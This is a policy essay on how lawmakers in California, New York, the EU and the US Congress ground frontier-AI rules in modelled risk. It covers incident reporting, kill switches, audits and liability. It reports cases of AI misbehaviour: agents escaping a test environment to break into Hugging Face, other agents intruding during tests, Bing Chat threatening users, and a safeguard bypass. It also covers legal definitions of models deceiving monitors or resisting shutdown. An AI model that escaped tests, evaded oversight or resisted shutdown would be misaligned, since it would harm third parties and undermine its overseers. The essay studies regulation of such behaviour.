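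The most demanding use of risk modelling would be to enforce a legal limit, such as a rule that no developer may release a model that adds more than a certain expected loss per year. Touzet and colleagues describe a system in which developers would model the risk, independent experts would audit the work, and a regulator would compare the result with a limit set in advance. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks developers to model the most serious risks.

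The current estimates can't support such a limit. If the limit were $500 million a year, the estimated risk from the ransomware scenario with October 2025's AI would be below it under some reasonable assumptions and above it under others, so a developer that chose its own experts could probably get the result it wanted. The limit would also have to apply to the total risk, but Murray and colleagues had to make their scenarios so narrow that the total can't be calculated from them. Acceptable results for the nine scenarios would not show that the risk from the other 551 combinations was acceptable.

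Aviation's limit on catastrophic failures works better because manufacturers can measure how often many of the parts fail. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine probabilities with fixed rules about what must never happen, such as the European ban on aircraft that a single failure could destroy. AI developers would find it hard to prove that a model meets such a rule, because they can't trace its behaviour to parts that somebody designed. They could more easily prove things about the equipment around it, such as whether a computer used for testing has any internet connection.

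## On what grounds have lawmakers required AI safeguards?

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. It would have required developers to write plans for preventing catastrophes and submit them to the state's attorney general. The attorney general could have held a developer liable if a model it controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Developers would also have needed a way to turn their models off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

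No AI model had caused a catastrophe of that kind, so supporters could rely only on modelled risks, without agreed probabilities. Several members of Congress, including Zoe Lofgren, pressed this point in a letter to Newsom, writing that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties or creating harmful weapons (quoted by Casper and colleagues).

In the California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but objected that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. Such an analysis would use measurements of past progress to estimate where the technology is heading, so he was asking for a better modelled case. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, and that it might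 give the public a false sense of security because it ignored smaller models.

### California asks for information first

Newsom then asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Bommasani and colleagues took no side on any bill. They noted that experts disagree about the probability of severe harm. To learn more, they recommended that developers publish information about their models, that outsiders be able to test the models, and that employees who report dangers have legal protection. They also warned that early choices about a technology are hard to reverse, which is a reason not to postpone all action until the evidence is complete.

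In September 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which follows much of this advice. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must also send the state summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments for models it uses internally. It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

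SB 53 requires companies to model the risks of their own products, but it doesn't limit the risk they may accept or prescribe a particular safeguard, so a company can comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the law's threshold for a large developer.

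The law defines an incident narrowly. Three of the four kinds it lists involve death, injury or some other actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside tests designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the attack would have to fit the fourth kind. The agents got around controls by escaping from a test environment, but it is debatable whether they deceived OpenAI in doing so. The first American incident-reporting law for frontier AI may therefore not clearly cover the best-known incident so far.

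New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. When Bommasani and colleagues were writing, legislators in New York and Illinois were considering bills that would require annual outside audits, which California's law does not require.

### Europe requires developers to reduce the risk

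The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ calculations to train it. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents. The amount of computation is a rough measure of how capable a model is likely to be, rather than a record of incidents or an estimate of the probability of harm. It is practical to use because a developer knows it before anything goes wrong.

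A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets out the details. Signatories analyse at least four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each one, they build scenarios of how the model could lead to harm, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and compare the result with criteria they set beforehand. They must also report serious incidents, within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

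In principle, developers could use the reports to update their models, as the NRC does in its precursor programme. But the code leaves most of the modelling to developers, and earlier attempts to model cyberattacks suggest that two competent teams could easily get results that differ by a factor of ten.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaking them only in August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, which gives companies a much stronger reason to comply than they have in California. The Commission has had this power for four months, which is too short a time to tell whether companies have become safer.

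### A bill from before the Hugging Face attack

Of two bills in the US Congress from the summer of 2026, one came before the attack became public and the other came just after. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the first, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (GovInfo, 2026), on 25 June. The Department of Commerce would decide which models are capable enough to pose significant risks, and their developers would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it. In the most serious cases, Commerce would have to notify congressional leaders within 48 hours.

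Moran's grounds were that the United States had no clear and formal mechanism for learning when something goes wrong with an AI system, according to the press release in the Gladewater Mirror, *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. A long list of past failures would have undermined this argument, since it would have meant the government was already learning about them.

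Reports under the bill would cover attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and signs that a model can speed up the development of more powerful ones. They would also cover capabilities, such as the ability to help attack critical infrastructure, so a developer might have to report a worrying test result as well as an actual failure. This makes the bill useful to anyone building a risk model. By July the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and had no co-sponsors.

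### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the second bill with Moran on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The sponsors cited the attack in their announcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*. However, the attack does not appear in the bill, and the copy on Lieu's website, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face first disclosed the break-in. So the incident almost certainly did not prompt the draft, though it gave the sponsors a favourable time to introduce it. The train-brake law was likewise well under way before Chatsworth.

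The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It applies to any company that runs such a system, offers it to others over the internet, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts that pose a risk, and shut the system down completely. The Department of Homeland Security would write the rules through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, and would also have to consider less drastic measures, such as slowing a model down or switching off one capability.

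Four kinds of event count as an incident, which the company must report within 15 days:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage
- concealment by the system of what it can do, intends or has done from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

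Only the second requires any damage. Read literally, the fourth is very broad. If a company handles 10 million agent runs a day and one in 100,000 pursues some small unintended goal, such as deleting files to free up space, the company would have to report 100 incidents a day. The bill lets the department revise the definitions of a covered company and a covered technology every year, but not the definition of an incident.

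If the department decides that an incident has occurred, it can order the company to act, up to a full shutdown. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but must obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day. At that rate, the smallest company covered would lose a year's revenue from the system in 25 days. Other violations could cost up to $2 million a day.

The department could not issue an emergency order on a probability alone. Suppose that shutting a model down for a day would cost its users $100 million, and that a runaway agent might do $10 billion of damage if nobody stopped it. A shutdown would be worth its cost if the chance of that damage were above 1%. But the bill requires an incident to have happened already, so the department might have to wait even if the risk were 20%. It could also order a shutdown after an incident that posed hardly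 any further danger. The order has to be proportionate, which offers some protection against unnecessary shutdowns but doesn't let the department act before an incident.

### Does the attack support a kill switch?

The attack may not have counted as an incident under the bill. All four kinds of incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out this gap, and that one of the models was unreleased, while the bill covers systems that a company offers to others. Lieu could reply that the agents were outside the test once they reached Hugging Face's computers. The bill's definition of red-teaming supports this reply, because it requires a controlled environment. But OpenAI's lawyers would surely point to "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't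 define.

The sponsors could fix that with a few words. The bigger problem is that a switch would probably not have stopped the attack. OpenAI says its agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but it didn't work out until 20 July that they had probably done so, and then moved to contain them. For a week the company didn't know it had anything to switch off, so the incident is much better evidence for monitoring agents and isolating tests than for a shutdown requirement.

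A more relevant episode came earlier, in June, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended access for everybody, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This shows that a developer can already switch off a model on its own servers, but may find it hard to switch off only part of the service. The episode gives some support to the bill's gentler options, although checking nationality is a different problem from spotting a dangerous account.

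If companies can already shut their models down, the requirement would cost them little but also prevent little harm today. Its main benefits would be protection against more capable future agents, which might copy themselves elsewhere or resist being switched off, and a clear government power to order a shutdown. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, told Roll Call that no law guarantees that companies can stop a system that has escaped human control. This argument rests on modelled risk and may well be sufficient to justify an inexpensive safeguard, but the attack on Hugging Face adds little to it.

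Moran's earlier bill fits the attack better, even though he proposed it before the attack was publicly known. Agents that break out of a test are evading human oversight, and his announcement mentions no exception for tests. A seven-day reporting deadline would not have helped OpenAI notice the attack sooner, but the government would have received an official account soon after OpenAI noticed.

The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu argued in August that continuing hacks by AI agents made it urgent to pass the bill in 2026, and in November he still hoped for a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January. If there isn't one, he will have to reintroduce the bill, but he will be in a better position because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and House Democrats have chosen him as caucus chair.

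### Audits, investigations and liability

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of frontier models to plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, adds that a new Commerce Department official would license the auditors and have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the plans. Those minimums would close one gap in California's law, which lets companies write undemanding plans for themselves.

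The two sponsors' June draft, published before the attack, already required incident reports. By July they had cut the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The news that month may have been the reason, though New York had already chosen 72 hours. In the July bill, three of the four kinds of reportable incident require no harm, compared with one of four in California. The post also observes that the bill would let the government see a lot but act only on large events.

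The original FRONTIER Act would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add audits of companies that use AI to build new AI models with little human involvement. By late November she had published a summary of the new version but not its text.

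House Republicans have proposed the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would set up a board similar to the NTSB within CISA. It would investigate major cyber incidents, including those involving AI, and recommend ways to prevent them. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* notes that the board could not impose rules and would need a majority vote to open an investigation. The NTSB cannot impose rules either, but its investigations established what automatic train brakes had to do. An AI board could likewise establish what safeguards for agents have to do. Requiring a vote is a drawback, because a board that votes to investigate only spectacular cases would miss the small precursors that are often the most useful.

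Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wants to use liability instead. On 29 September he announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and at a hearing the next day he compared AI to any other product that injures people (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026)). Liability avoids much of the argument about evidence because the company, not a regulator, has to estimate the probability of harm in advance, and it does so privately, knowing that it will pay if it is wrong. This works when a hospital loses a day's records, but much less well for an epidemic, since the damage could exceed everything the company owns and nobody might be able to prove that its model was the cause.

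Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that Congress should adopt strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was not careless. He said hacking laws can be hard to apply to agents because prosecutors may have to prove intent. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests AI models, wanted evaluators to work inside developers while models are being trained and used internally. Since the Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased model, his proposal addresses the incident more directly than any audit of finished products would.

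President Trump, meanwhile, has favoured a voluntary approach. On 29 September the White House announced that AI executives had signed a commitment to "layers of controls and audits". Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Senator Andy Kim, the senior Democrat at the hearing, said the next day that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

| Measure | Main grounds | What it asks of companies | Position in December 2026 |
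|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Possible catastrophe | Safety plans, liability, ability to shut models off | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 | Possible catastrophe, too little information | Published frameworks, risk assessments, incident reports | In force |
| RAISE Act | Possible catastrophe | Much the same, with faster reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Capability, judged by computing power | Testing, reduction of risk, incident reports | In force, with fines since August |
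| AI Incident Reporting Act | Too little information | Reports within seven days | Not passed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Possible catastrophe, later the July attack | Ability to shut models off, incident reports | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Possible catastrophe | Risk plans, incident reports, outside audits | Under revision |
| Hawley's liability plan | Hacks by AI agents | Payment for harm from reckless design | Not passed |
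| White House accord | Safety and public trust | Controls and audits | Voluntary |

None of the measures in force began with a series of AI accidents. Legislators, unlike agencies, could act on modelled risk without having to prove a significant risk, but most were cautious and asked companies for information. The European measure is the only one in the table that both has legal force and requires developers to reduce the risk itself.

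### Is it too early to regulate?

While SB 1047 was before the legislature, the policy writer Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation* that California should wait until somebody had demonstrated that AI models could cause a catastrophe. He thought such evidence would lead to a better bill, aimed at the right danger, and probably to a federal law instead of a state one. He also worried that acting sooner would set a precedent, since almost any of the other promising technologies arriving in the next decade could look dangerous in theory.

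One objection to waiting is that it might leave no time to act. Ball replied that this would require three things to happen together. First, models must leap from doing little harm to being able to cause a catastrophe. Second, somebody must fail to control them. He listed four ways this could happen: the most advanced models might be freely downloadable from the start, developers might guard their closed models badly, other companies might quickly release equally dangerous open models, or a hostile group might build its own. Third, governments must do nothing for the 6 to 18 months this would take. Ball found the leap quite plausible but the other two conditions unlikely.

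It helps to put numbers on this (they are invented). If each of the four routes has a 10% chance and they are independent, the chance of at least one is 34%. With a 50% chance of a sudden leap and a 20% chance that governments respond too slowly, the chance that waiting is a disastrous mistake is

$0.5 \times 0.34 \times 0.2 \approx 3\%$

Ball is right that the outcome is improbable because it depends on a chain of conditions. But a 3% chance of a $100 billion catastrophe is an expected loss of $3 billion. His argument is strong against an expensive requirement that would remove little of this risk, but it weakens as a requirement gets cheaper or removes more of the risk.

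The events of 2026 have tested parts of the chain. Ball expected leading companies to monitor their closed models carefully, and thought it would be surprising if Anthropic were less careful than OpenAI. Both companies have since had agents break into other organisations' systems during tests. But he was right that governments would not be indifferent. In June, the Commerce Department used existing powers to restrict two models because of one research finding, and a new bill followed within days of the disclosure of the July attack. Yet more than four months later, Congress had not passed any of the bills described here. A government can pay close attention and still act slowly. For example, the train-brake law came 39 years after the Darien collision.

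Casper and colleagues also argue against waiting for evidence, because the companies that hold most of the evidence about AI choose what to publish. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so other developers could not learn from it. Some harms are also hard to measure. Researchers can easily count a chatbot's openly offensive statements, but subtler bias often remains after its developer has trained those statements away. A rule of "no regulation without evidence" therefore makes it harder to regulate harms that are easy to hide or hard to measure.

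Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They print a 1965 statement on smoking and a 1990 one on climate change beside the 2024 letter against SB 1047, and invite readers to guess which is which. The resemblance is striking but is weak evidence about AI, because people who asked for proof of dangers that turned out to be imaginary probably used the same words, and they aren't quoted today. Casper and colleagues add that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* had seventeen authors, five of whom had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose. Readers should know about those affiliations, but they don't weaken the argument for requiring stronger evidence for costlier policies.

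They conclude that a lack of evidence is a reason to regulate, but only through process rules, and in particular those that produce evidence. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label is a process rule. Without this restriction, their argument would justify more regulation the less anyone knew. Ball's objections to SB 1047 have much less force against a process rule such as a duty to report.

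### Paying for information

An invented example shows why this middle position is attractive. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year, and the regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that it would prevent $4 billion of harm a year and an 80% chance that it would do nothing. The expected benefit is $800 million, so the regulator leaves it out. If reports from companies could reveal for certain which case was true, the regulator would require the safeguard in the 20% of cases where it is needed and gain $3 billion a year each time. The information is therefore worth

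$0.2 \times \$3 \text{ billion} = \$600 \text{ million}$

a year. Even if the reports revealed a real need only one time in ten, they would be worth $60 million, which is far more than reporting is likely to cost, judging by NHTSA's scheme for car crashes.

People who fear over-regulation may object that companies will have to pay for audits and lawyers as well as forms, and that a regulator that receives many reports will find reasons to demand more. People who fear a catastrophe can object that the calculation assumes the information arrives in time. If the first clear report is of an epidemic, the regulator learns of the danger only after the harm is done. A company also has to notice an incident before it can report it, which took OpenAI a week in July.

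Legislators can avoid some of the delay by setting triggers in advance. They would decide now what evidence would justify a safeguard, and the requirement would take effect when that evidence appeared, without another debate in Congress. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* calls for something like this, a blueprint that matches policy responses to different conditions. Casper and colleagues found that proposal too vague to be workable, and worried that people could use similar arguments to delay action. Ball might object that triggers written before anyone understands the danger are as much a guess as SB 1047 was. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to provide for revising thresholds or replacing the measure, because the technology changes so fast.

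A precise trigger also needs a rule about who must prove whether it has been met. Suppose a law required stronger isolation for any model whose agents take unsanctioned actions in more than 1% of test runs. If the requirement applies until the developer shows that the rate is below 1%, then by the rule of three the developer needs about 300 runs without a failure. If it applies only once the regulator shows that the rate is above 1%, the law can easily miss a dangerous model. A model that misbehaves in 2% of runs would fail two or three times in 122 runs, the number in the British tests, and two failures are compatible with a true rate as low as 0.2%. With those results, the model would need the safeguard only if the burden of proof were on the developer.
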